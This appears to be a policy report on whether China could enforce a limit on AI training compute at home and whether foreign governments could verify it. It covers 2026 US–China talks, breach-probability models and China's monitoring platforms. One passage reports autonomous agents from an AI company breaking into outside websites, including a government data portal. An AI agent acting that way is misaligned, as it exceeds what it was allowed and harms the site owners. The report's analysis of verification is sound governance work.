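# Chinese State Control of AI Compute and Whether Foreign Governments Could Verify It

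## Limits on AI compute and the state of US–China talks

In AI, "compute" means both the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform. Developers build a model by training it, which means using software to adjust billions of internal numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. A training run for one of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Using the finished model, called inference, also requires compute.

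The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and proposals for restraint between them usually focus on compute. A compute limit is a rule that caps training runs, chips or data centers above a stated size, or requires their owners to report them. The two countries have not agreed to any such limit. One would be of little use to either country unless the other government could make its own companies and agencies comply and foreigners could verify that they did.

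### Why compute

A limit on what a model can do would be hard to verify, though that is the natural thing to limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, rates present techniques for looking inside a model as inadequate for proving its properties to an outside party. Limits on algorithms and data would be no easier to verify, because anyone can copy them and carry them across a border on a drive.

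Chips are physical objects that have to be made, shipped, housed, cooled and powered, so a government can stop their delivery in a way that it cannot stop the spread of an idea. Chips and the operations they perform can also be counted, which lets negotiators write numerical limits into an agreement. Nobody has found a way to build frontier models without chips, and the computing resources used for training have doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

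Supply is also concentrated in one company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a monitoring system would need the cooperation of few firms. In China's case, this is the advantage most likely to erode. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Chinese buyers are placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can get under US export licenses, because they are trying to build their own chips. He thinks they are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even so, the more chips China makes at home, the less useful TSMC's orders are for estimating how many it has.

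Compute is also only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people worry about. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a training run that stays under this year's cap may still produce a model that the cap was meant to prevent. Models that "reason" at length before answering can also gain abilities during use, without a new training run. A compute limit therefore needs revision as methods change, and it can't guarantee that capabilities stay limited even if everyone complies.

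### Measuring it

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. PFLOPS measures speed, and one PFLOPS is a million billion (10¹⁵) operations a second. The two differ in the same way as kilometers and kilometers per hour. The difference matters in government statistics on computing power, because a country's total in PFLOPS shows its capacity but not how that capacity was used.

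Speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip commonly used for comparison, peaks at about 1 PFLOPS in the sixteen-bit format FP16 and about twice that in the eight-bit format FP8. A PFLOPS figure given without its format may be off by a factor of two or more.

Analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The conversion is easy in FP16: a data center with a peak of 10,000 PFLOPS holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips stand in its racks. (It is a rough measure. Two sites with the same peak can differ a good deal in memory and in the links between chips, and both matter for training.)

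To get from chips to the size of a training run, multiply:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

At 40% of their peak, a plausible share for a large training run, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day, and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same total takes about 290 days. A violator can therefore use fewer chips and train for longer, though a model that takes most of a year to train may be behind competing models when it is finished.

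### What a limit could say

The first possible limit is a cap on the compute used to train any one model, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. This option comes closest to restraining frontier development, but it is hard to verify because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Verifiers would have to establish what the chips did and, if a developer split a training run across several firms or countries, add up the compute used in each.

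A cap on chips or on the size of data centers is easier to verify, because hardware stays in place for years and inspectors can count it. But the same chips serve hospitals, shopping sites, weather forecasting and armies, so a cap restricts all of those uses at once.

The mildest rule would require developers to declare large training runs in advance but would not ban any. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which developers notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies and other compute providers would confirm the notification before granting access to their machines. At first, this would apply only to the largest runs. The board considers the scheme technically feasible but does not address the politics.

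*Proving the Negative*, an essay by Mark Daley (2026) for the national-security site War on the Rocks, turns the duty to declare into a bargain between the United States and China. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls the bargain a reference case, and its core makes a convenient reference agreement: each side declares every training run above a set size and conducts none undeclared. He leaves the size open. A sensible threshold depends partly on how small a hidden run outsiders could detect, which is a separate question.

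Under Daley's proposal, national law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, meaning inspection under agreed rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The timing of detection matters a great deal, because if it comes after a developer has trained the model and copied it elsewhere, the other side learns of the breach but has had no warning.

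The agreement provides only warning. Both countries keep building larger models, but each gives up the chance to surprise the other. Daley thinks this could suit both if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency scramble to catch up would outweigh any gain from concealment. If a big enough lead did confer a permanent advantage, the country behind would still want the warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it. Daley assumes, without claiming to have shown, that a range of acceptable bargains exists. He also argues that inspection good enough to reassure one side can look like espionage to the other.

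He keeps his bargain bilateral to simplify the analysis, but says a real one would need to include other states that host chips. The US government has tightened its curbs on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centers in third countries, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The companies had been using sites in Southeast Asia to train models on hardware they could not buy. A declaration duty that applied only inside China would miss those training runs.

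### Where the talks stand

US–China talks are a long way from limits on AI compute. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and the current arrangements on AI date from September. That month, officials held a first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), so the officials who negotiate tariffs are also handling AI.

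The leaders then met in Washington. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item. The governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes substantially the same agreement but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither account includes a limit on compute or a duty to report training runs.

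The incident channel is the closest thing to a reporting duty, but the two governments have yet to define an incident. One obvious use would be a case like those of the summer, when autonomous agents from the American company OpenAI broke into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The reference agreement has roughly the same structure, with a national duty and an international threshold on top. The difference is that an incident report comes after the event,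 and nothing announced so far would let anyone check whether a government has withheld one.

On November 10 Bessent set out American aims in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sharing test methods may do some good, but neither side would learn from it how large a model the other was training.

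Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC in an interview that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions the two countries keeping AI under human control but no restriction on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according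 to the same report.

The Shenzhen understanding would be much harder to verify than a compute limit. It concerns a decision inside a military chain of command, which leaves no building or power line for an outsider to observe, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It shows that the two leaders can agree on a principle about AI, but it is poor evidence that they would accept a numerical limit with verification.

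The United States has openly opposed slowing AI development. After the September summit, Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA reported that at APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said that it had some bad elements and needed watching. China has shown its resistance more through its actions. Xi speaks of human control, but the September list of results contains no promise about the pace or scale of development. Chinese companies are working to replace American chips, and the government denounces the new curbs on rented computing as "economic coercion". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which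 makes any talks on cooperation harder.

聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had confirmed November 27 for the next round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi were expecting to meet again at the Group of 20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. The talks have not produced a compute limit so far. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told the news agency AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and there has been little evidence to the contrary since then.

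But governments have changed their minds about arms control before, sometimes after a scare, and the technical side of an agreement takes years to prepare. Even if Beijing accepted the reference agreement and could make every laboratory, cloud company and ministry in China comply, Washington would still need a way to verify that they were complying.

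## Enforcing a limit and verifying it: two separate abilities

Enforceability is a government's ability to make the actors under its authority keep to a limit. These actors include companies, cloud providers, local governments, and the government's own ministries and army. Verifiability is a foreign government's ability to tell whether the host country, where the chips are located, is keeping to the limit, based on evidence the host could not easily fake. Both are matters of degree and depend on the limit in question. A government may be able to enforce a cap on the size of data centers but not one on training runs.

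Evidence helps a foreign government verify a limit only to the extent that the host would find it difficult to fake, for example because the foreign government collected it independently or because a forgery would have to match many other records. A ministry could send a foreign government the power bills of every data center in the country. Genuine bills would be informative, but the ministry could have forged them.

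*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verifiability as the extent to which states in an agreement can determine whether the others are complying, which is close to the meaning here. That report mostly uses "enforcement" to mean what states do to each other after a breach, such as imposing sanctions, whereas here it means what a government does at home.

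Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that enforcing a limit and verifying it require different tools. To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as usable today, and a national regulator that can demand the records and punish anyone who falsifies them can make good use of it. A foreign government would have to trust that the same records were accurate. It would prefer something like a meter inside each chip that the host could not alter, but no working version exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it.

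Software that recognizes AI training from a data center's power use and network traffic has the same weakness. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool the software, but no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. These results might satisfy a regulator dealing with mostly law-abiding companies, but they would not satisfy a government checking on a rival.

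### One undeclared training run

Suppose China has signed the reference agreement on declaring large training runs, and a company in western China starts an undeclared one. Domestic monitoring is the state's ability to notice the run, and enforceability is its ability to stop it. If a ministry in Beijing orders a shutdown, the grid operator may cut the power within the hour, or the provincial government, which wants to keep the data center, may find reasons to delay. Monitoring makes enforcement easier, but a state can see a violation and fail to stop it. It can also prevent violations without seeing much, such as by blocking shipments of chips.

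A ministry that can stop the run may be unwilling to, perhaps because the army wants the model. Harack and colleagues exclude intentions from what states can verify. They think declarations of intent can help build norms, but a foreign government can check only actions that leave observable evidence.

A limit is verifiable to the extent that Washington can use its own evidence to detect a training run that breaks it. Beijing's assurance that the limit is being followed is credible if Washington believes it. Allies often believe each other without checking, while a rival may still have doubts after an inspection because it suspects that the inspectors saw only what the host wanted them to see.

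Enforceability and verifiability can occur in any combination. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| | Foreigners can verify the limit | Foreigners cannot verify the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **The government can enforce the limit** | A state caps the number of chips in each data center and shuts down any site that exceeds the cap. Foreign inspectors count the chips, and independent records of chip production leave few unaccounted for. | A ministry reads the logs of every cloud company and can halt any training run in minutes. Foreign governments receive a yearly letter saying that there were no violations. |
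| **The government cannot enforce the limit** | A weak central government bans data centers above a certain size. A provincial governor builds one anyway, and it shows up clearly on foreign satellite images. | A state bans large training runs, but companies split them among hundreds of small rented sites. Neither the ministry nor any foreign agency can tell what the chips are doing. |

In the lower left cell, verification works and reveals that the limit is being broken. In the upper right cell, the government may be complying fully, but it cannot prove this to other governments.

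### Two kinds of breach

A state-ordered breach is a violation that the central government decides on or knowingly permits. An unauthorized breach is a violation by a company, local government or other actor against the central government's orders.

The distinction resembles the one political scientist Robert Putnam drew in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) between voluntary and involuntary defection from an agreement. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks its word because it benefits from cheating, and involuntarily when it can't deliver what it promised because people at home will not ratify the deal. Putnam uses "ratify" to cover more than a formal vote. If a government agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund and the country's labor unions withhold the cooperation it needs, ratification has failed even if parliament approved the program. A cloud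 company that kept renting chips for undeclared training runs would undermine a compute limit in much the same way.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where negotiators worried less about deliberate cheating than about whether President Jimmy Carter could get his energy promises past opponents at home. When a government has firm control over its companies and provinces, foreigners can be fairly confident that it could keep its promises, so their main worry is that it will choose not to.

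Domestic control reduces unauthorized breaches through licenses, inspections and the threat of prison. By itself, it does not prevent a state-ordered breach, because the officials who would have to stop it answer to the people who ordered it. Control may also help the government keep such a breach secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat state-ordered breaches as the main threat in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that governments will play a major role in AI development and that the serious attempts to evade the rules will come from well-resourced states.

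The line between the two is not always clear. An official who suspects that a company is breaking the limit may avoid asking. The government then doesn't know for certain about the breach, but outsiders would have good reason to treat deliberate ignorance as permission. Honest mistakes are also possible. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida, 1996) formalized Putnam's idea and found that incomplete information about what domestic actors want is crucial to explaining failed ratification. By the same logic, a government might accept a compute limit in good faith and learn only later how much its provinces disliked it.

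Putnam warns that a negotiator might pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. A government that deliberately broke a compute limit would therefore have a reason to blame a rogue company. That excuse is more believable from a government with weak control, so a state that advertises its control over the AI industry makes the excuse harder to use.

### The chance of an undetected breach

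A small probability model can show how control and detection combine. Take a fixed period, such as one year, and let:

- q be the chance that the state orders a breach
- e be the chance of an unauthorized breach if the state does not order one
- s be the chance that outsiders detect a state-ordered breach
- f be the chance that outsiders detect an unauthorized breach

An undetected breach can come about in two ways. The state may order one and outsiders may miss it, which has probability q(1 − s). Or the state may order nothing, with probability 1 − q, and somebody else may break the limit and escape notice, which gives (1 − q)e(1 − f). The two can't both happen, because e applies only when the state has ordered nothing, so their probabilities add up to the total chance of an undetected breach, U:

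U = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)e(1 − f)

The model leaves out a lot. It treats all breaches as equally bad, although a secret national project would probably be much larger than one run by a company. It also omits unauthorized breaches in any year when the state orders one. A breach counts as detected only if outsiders learn of it in time to respond.

It needs separate values for s and f because a state and a company would hide breaches differently. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof verification system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware and ask how much the remaining 20% should worry the other side. A company that breaks the limit has to use whatever chips it can get, most of which the system covers, while a government that plans a breach can run it on the uncovered 20%. The system might therefore catch most unauthorized breaches but almost none that the state orders.

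The numbers in the next table are illustrative and do not estimate the behavior of China or any other country. The last column gives the share of the undetected risk that comes from state-ordered breaches.

| Case | q | e | s | f | U | State-ordered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose control | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.148 | 27% |
| Tight control | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.058 | 69% |
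| Tight control, state better at hiding | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.088 | 80% |
| The same, state more inclined to cheat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.224 | 94% |

In the first case, the state-ordered part of the risk is 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the unauthorized part is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.108, so most of the risk comes from people disobeying the government.

Tighter control then cuts e from 0.30 to 0.05, and the total falls from 0.148 to 0.058. This is a big improvement for the outside world, and it happened without better detection. But the state-ordered part stays at 0.04, so even perfect control, with e at zero, could not bring the total below that. Tighter control also makes the rogue-company excuse less believable, because the state-ordered share of the breaches that outsiders detect rises from 27% to 69%.

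In the third case, outsiders' chance of detecting a state-ordered breach drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The total rises to 0.088, still well below the starting point of 0.148. Because q is only 0.10, a loss of detection can't cancel the gain from control. Even if outsiders had no chance of detecting a state-ordered breach, the total would be 0.118.

In the last case, q is 0.30 and the total is 0.224, the worst in the table. Some of that increase would have happened under loose control too. A state with the same q but the original values of everything else has a total of 0.204. So if a state is this inclined to cheat, outsiders are slightly worse off under tight control with poorer detection than under loose control with better detection.

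Tighter control (e down from 0.30 to 0.05) combined with poorer detection (s down from 0.6 to 0.3) reduces the total risk if q is below 0.25 and increases it if q is above 0.25. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but there will be one whenever control makes unauthorized breaches rarer and state-ordered ones harder to detect. Two analysts could therefore agree about how much control Beijing has and still disagree about whether it reduces the total risk, because they disagree about q.

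The best place to direct effort also changes. In the first case, lowering e by 0.10 reduces the total by 0.036, while raising s by 0.10 reduces it by only 0.01. In the last case, eliminating unauthorized breaches would reduce the total by just 0.014, while restoring s to 0.6 would reduce it by 0.09. Once a state controls its own companies, more domestic enforcement does little for foreign governments.

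### What a clean record is worth

A foreign government never observes q or e directly. It starts with a prior, a belief about how likely a breach is, and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule specifies how large the revision should be.

An outsider who learns how tightly a state controls its companies can adjust their estimate of the chance of a breach before inspecting any data centers. The chance of some breach, detected or not, is q + (1 − q)e, which is 0.37 under loose control and 0.145 under tight control.

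The stronger the verification, the more the outsider should learn from a year in which it detects nothing. If detection systems never raise false alarms, the chance that a breach occurred despite a clean record is U divided by the chance of a clean record. Under tight control with s at 0.6, a clean year lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of a breach from 14.5% to 6.4%. With s at 0.3, it lowers the estimate only to 9.3%. If s and f were both zero, the estimate would stay at 14.5%, because the outsider would detect nothing whether or not anyone had cheated.

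For state-ordered breaches alone, a clean record multiplies the odds of a breach by 1 − s. If one American official puts the chance that Beijing has ordered a breach at 10% and a more suspicious colleague puts it at 30%, a clean year with s at 0.3 should lower their estimates to about 7% and 23%. With s at 0.9, their estimates should fall to about 1% and 4%. Unlike reassurance, good verification can therefore bring people who started far apart close enough to support the same agreement.

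Specialists in nuclear arms control use the same approach. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* describes a Bayesian framework that combines an assumed level of prior trust with the characteristics of the monitoring data, including their uncertainty. In *An in-depth case study*, Beaumont, Day and colleagues model a nuclear inspection as a network of linked probabilities. They start from the fact that, in practice, verification does not give the parties complete information about each other.

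Checks made in different years are rarely independent, so several years without a detected breach are weaker evidence of compliance than they would be if the checks were independent. Three independent checks, each with a 0.6 chance of detection, would all miss a breach only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if a satellite misses a hidden data center because it is inside an ordinary factory, next year's satellite will probably miss it for the same reason, and the second year's result adds little evidence.

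### Can a strong prior replace verification?

Foreign governments might not need verification at all if they were confident enough that Beijing wanted to comply and that nobody in China could disobey it. The formula gives this idea limited support. With q and e both at 0.01 and no detection, U is about 0.02, lower than in any case in the table. Governments have accepted unverified agreements before, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' view that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. That decision therefore depended on the stakes as well as on trust.

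Such a strong prior would be hard to justify. Evidence of control supports a low e but has no direct bearing on q, and if control is perfect and outsiders can detect nothing, U equals q. A confident estimate of q would have to rest on Beijing's interests and past conduct. Foreigners interpret both in different ways, and the interests can change with a new leader or technical breakthrough.

The prior also depends partly on verification. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a country, Blue, that has signed a treaty with another, Red, and doesn't know which of three types Red is. Violators cheat even if Blue is watching, Compliers keep the treaty even if Blue isn't, and Deterrables comply only because they fear detection. Suppose Blue gives Red a 5% chance of being a Violator and a 25% chance of being a Deterrable (these numbers are illustrative too).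 With detection good enough to deter, q is 0.05. Without it, q is 0.30. Several years without apparent violations therefore wouldn't show that Blue can safely dismiss the inspectors, because Red may have complied only because of them.

This may also explain the last two rows of the table. A state that sees outsiders' chance of detecting cheating fall from 0.6 to 0.3 has more reason to cheat, so a fall in s may raise q. The two changes would then happen together, and poor detection would do more damage than the third row shows.

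A president may privately trust a counterpart, but the agreement has to survive legislators, generals and the next president. In his War on the Rocks essay, Daley observes that domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. The president's private trust does not help much with them, whereas inspection results can be shown to a committee.

The objection holds in a weaker form, because trust can reduce how much verification an agreement needs. In Weissenberger's model, Blue sets its threshold for detecting violations according to what it believes about Red. If the limit is mild and a country would gain little by cheating, modest checks may be enough. Limits on frontier AI are poorly suited to going without verification, since Harack and colleagues expect that states may want significant certainty about anything with such high strategic value.

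### Verifying another government's enforcement

Foreign governments could leave inspection of the data centers to the host's regulators and check only whether those regulators are doing their jobs. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification. An international body could certify that a country had put the agreed rules into its law, as happens in civil aviation and shipping, or countries could send teams of experts to assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for their rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect the host to prefer this arrangement, because a domestic regulator can keep the host's most valuable secrets from foreigners. They expect the country doing the checking to prefer direct verification, which gives it more reliable information.

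Indirect verification mostly provides evidence about e in the formula. A visiting team could assess whether companies had reason to obey by reading the licensing law, counting the regulator's staff and looking at the fines it had imposed. But Harack and colleagues point out that a state that could demonstrate its laws and even its enforcement actions would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly acting against them. For example, a government could run an excellent licensing system for every company in the country and secretly exempt one military laboratory.

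Research on AI agreements has paid too little attention to this problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study published in July for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide making an agreement work into three parts: preventing violations at monitored facilities, bringing newly made chips into those facilities, and finding hidden chips. For the first two, they describe measures they consider technically sufficient today, including tracking chips from the factory, stationing inspectors on site and, as a last resort, cutting the power. They list as a limitation that the study does not model how the United States and China would each verify that the other's domestic enforcement was working.

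They also leave open who would operate the system, which determines whether it provides enforcement or verification. If Chinese officials track the chips from Chinese factories and watch the cameras in Chinese data centers, the system strengthens enforcement, and Washington has to rely on their reports. If American or international inspectors do the same work with the same equipment, the system provides verification, at least for the sites they know about.

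*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for a joint technical body and separate verification by the United States and China. Each country would build on its existing intelligence services, so neither would have to rely entirely on the joint body or on the other's account of its own enforcement.

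## What the Chinese state can see and stop at home

If the Chinese government controls its AI industry tightly, unauthorized breaches of a compute limit should be rare. Its control is uneven, even though it is a one-party state that owns the telecom carriers and plans data centers years ahead. To enforce a limit, officials have to know where the chips are and what they are doing, decide who gets new ones, and stop a forbidden use before it finishes. Beijing has strong control over who gets new chips and can probably stop almost any civilian project once it has found it. It is weaker at monitoring, especially at finding out what the hardware is being used for.

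### Two platforms and a falling share

Two central agencies run separate monitoring systems. The National Data Administration, which answers to the state planning agency, is building a national network that would send computing tasks to wherever there are spare machines. Its monitoring and scheduling platform, still in trial operation, has a control room at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) runs the China Computing Power Platform.

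At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million PFLOPS (FP16) of AI computing capacity, or roughly 1.88 million H100-equivalents. The data administration's platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS of it, about 72%, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). More than 80% of the national total was in eight designated hubs.

Later reports disagree about the share of computing power under monitoring. *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (Science and Technology Daily, August 1, 2026) put it at approximately 70%. On August 9, state television said it was over 60%, as reported in HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. On August 29, the data administration officially reported a total of 2.45 million PFLOPS at the end of July, with 1.45 million under monitoring, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, Xinhua, 2026). Those figures give a share of 59%. The 70%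 figure was probably the March share, repeated after the total had changed.

| End of | Source of the figure | AI capacity, million PFLOPS | Connected to the data administration's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1.59 | |
| March 2026 | Official data at the Digital China Summit | 1.88 | 1.37 (about 72%) |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2.185 | |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.4 | |
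| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2.45 | 1.45 (59%) |
| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2.592 | |

Between March and July, China added 570,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity, and the platform added 80,000. Capacity not connected to the platform almost doubled, from 510,000 to 1 million PFLOPS. That is ten times what a month-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, although it is spread over many owners and sites.

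Most of the gap is probably a backlog of data centers waiting to be connected, with little deliberately hidden. By July, the eight hubs and three newer zones that pair data centers with power plants held over 85% of national capacity, or at least 2.08 million PFLOPS. Even if every monitored chip were in these hubs and zones, about 630,000 PFLOPS there would still not be connected to the platform. Beijing chose the locations, so it presumably knows about most of these buildings. For a limit to work, connections would still have to keep up with construction, and so far they haven't.

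The industry ministry's platform may fill some of the gap. In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring across all 31 provincial-level regions and at key computing companies by the end of the year, in two batches, to give the country "one ledger" of its computing resources, according to its own newspaper, 中国电子报 (2026). The telecom industry newspaper 人民邮电报 (2026) reported that the platform had connected ten provincial systems by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026. But connecting a provincial system doesn't mean that every data center in the province is connected. The ministry hasn't announced what share of capacity its platform covers, so there is no figure to compare with the data administration's 59%, and nobody has published how far the two systems overlap.

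The two agencies disagree on the total computing capacity they are monitoring. For the end of June, the industry ministry's chief engineer gave a total of 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2.185 million PFLOPS, according to the broadcaster CCTV. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS for the same date, as reported by Internet Info Agency (2026). The difference of 215,000 PFLOPS is about twice the capacity needed for that month-long run. Different definitions may explain it, and capacity is growing so fast that a few weeks' delay in counting would matter too. The ministry's latest figure, for the end of September, is 146% higher than a year earlier, according to IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026). A domestic regulator could tolerate a 10% uncertainty in a statistic used for planning, but it would be awkward if the regulator had to enforce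 a cap.

### Capacity, utilization and workloads

Officials could check how much computing a data center can do, how busy it is, and what it is working on. China's systems cover capacity fairly well, utilization partly, and the work itself only slightly.

The state first collected capacity data through forms that operators filled in. In January 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) told operators to register every computing center larger than 100 standard racks on the industry ministry's platform (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. If an H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, a site just under the threshold holds about 190 of them and would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would need more than 500 such sites to assemble 100,000 H100s without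 registering any. On paper, the register therefore covers any site that matters for a limit on frontier training.

Three months later the operators had to report again, this time for a joint national survey ordered by the planning agency, the industry ministry and the data administration. In a notice dated April 17, the Shanghai commission gave local companies until April 22 to respond, with two stamped paper copies and a USB drive. The survey covered sites in operation, under construction and planned. It asked for investment, computing capacity, the share of rack space in use, the number of chips and the proportion of them made in China.

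This is close to the inventory that a cap on chips or data-center size would require. But the companies reported on themselves, and the notice did not mention any visits to count the chips. Under its terms, the companies were primarily responsible for accuracy, errors would be traced and people held accountable, and submissions could not be changed except in special circumstances. The notice also banned leaking or selling the data.

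Automated monitoring should be an improvement, since software can report every day and nobody has to retype the numbers. An interface document for Xiamen's scheduling platform provides for daily reporting of basic and business indicators. The January 2026 order also calls for a mechanism to check data quality, but the ministry's newspaper gives no method. An article in 人民邮电报 celebrating the connection of all 31 provinces listed unclear baseline figures and lagging monitoring among the problems China had been facing. Automated monitoring also covers only the machines that someone has connected, so it would miss a hall of chips that an operator left off the system.

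The data administration's platform goes further on utilization. In People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory described real-time data on the distribution of resources, workload and utilization. "Workload" here most naturally means how much work a site has, which the operator needs to know before sending it more. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in Shenzhen can tell whether a site is training a language model or running a weather forecast.

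The industry ministry's plan for "interconnection nodes" comes closest to monitoring the work itself. These nodes are regional and industry exchanges through which customers can find and rent computing power. The construction plan gives each regional node a security system that collects live business information from the owners of the chips, the scheduling system and the applications. Such records could show that one customer had rented 20,000 chips for two months, but they would exist only for computing that passes through the exchange. The scheme's national service platform had gathered 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to 聯合新聞網. That is about 14% of the ministry's national total.

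A company training a model on its own chips does not need an exchange. The 2025 action plan behind the scheme covers "public computing power", and aims to connect the leading companies' share of it by 2026 and the country's by 2028. Joining can also be voluntary, in which case a company planning an undeclared training run would not apply. In June 2026, for example, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited suppliers to apply for connection to the city's platforms. Those accepted would report the type and scale of their computing power and might receive funding in return.

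### Deciding who gets chips and where they go

Beijing's strongest powers apply before a training run begins. One is the power to approve imports of foreign chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The following January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200 imports for a few large companies. The government refused one product and rationed another without passing a law. It did so to help domestic chipmakers, but it could use the same power to limit compute. As Chinese factories supply more of the market, though, it would also have to control deliveries from those factories, which import permits don't cover.

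The government can also act through companies it owns. The industry ministry addressed its interconnection plan directly to the state-owned carriers China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which run large cloud businesses as well as phone networks. These carriers also build computing facilities that national plans call for. China Mobile operates a data center in Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu, and China Telecom has opened a cluster of 10,000 domestic chips in the hub near Hong Kong. The government could use its existing chain of command to order these companies to limit how many chips they rent to any one customer.

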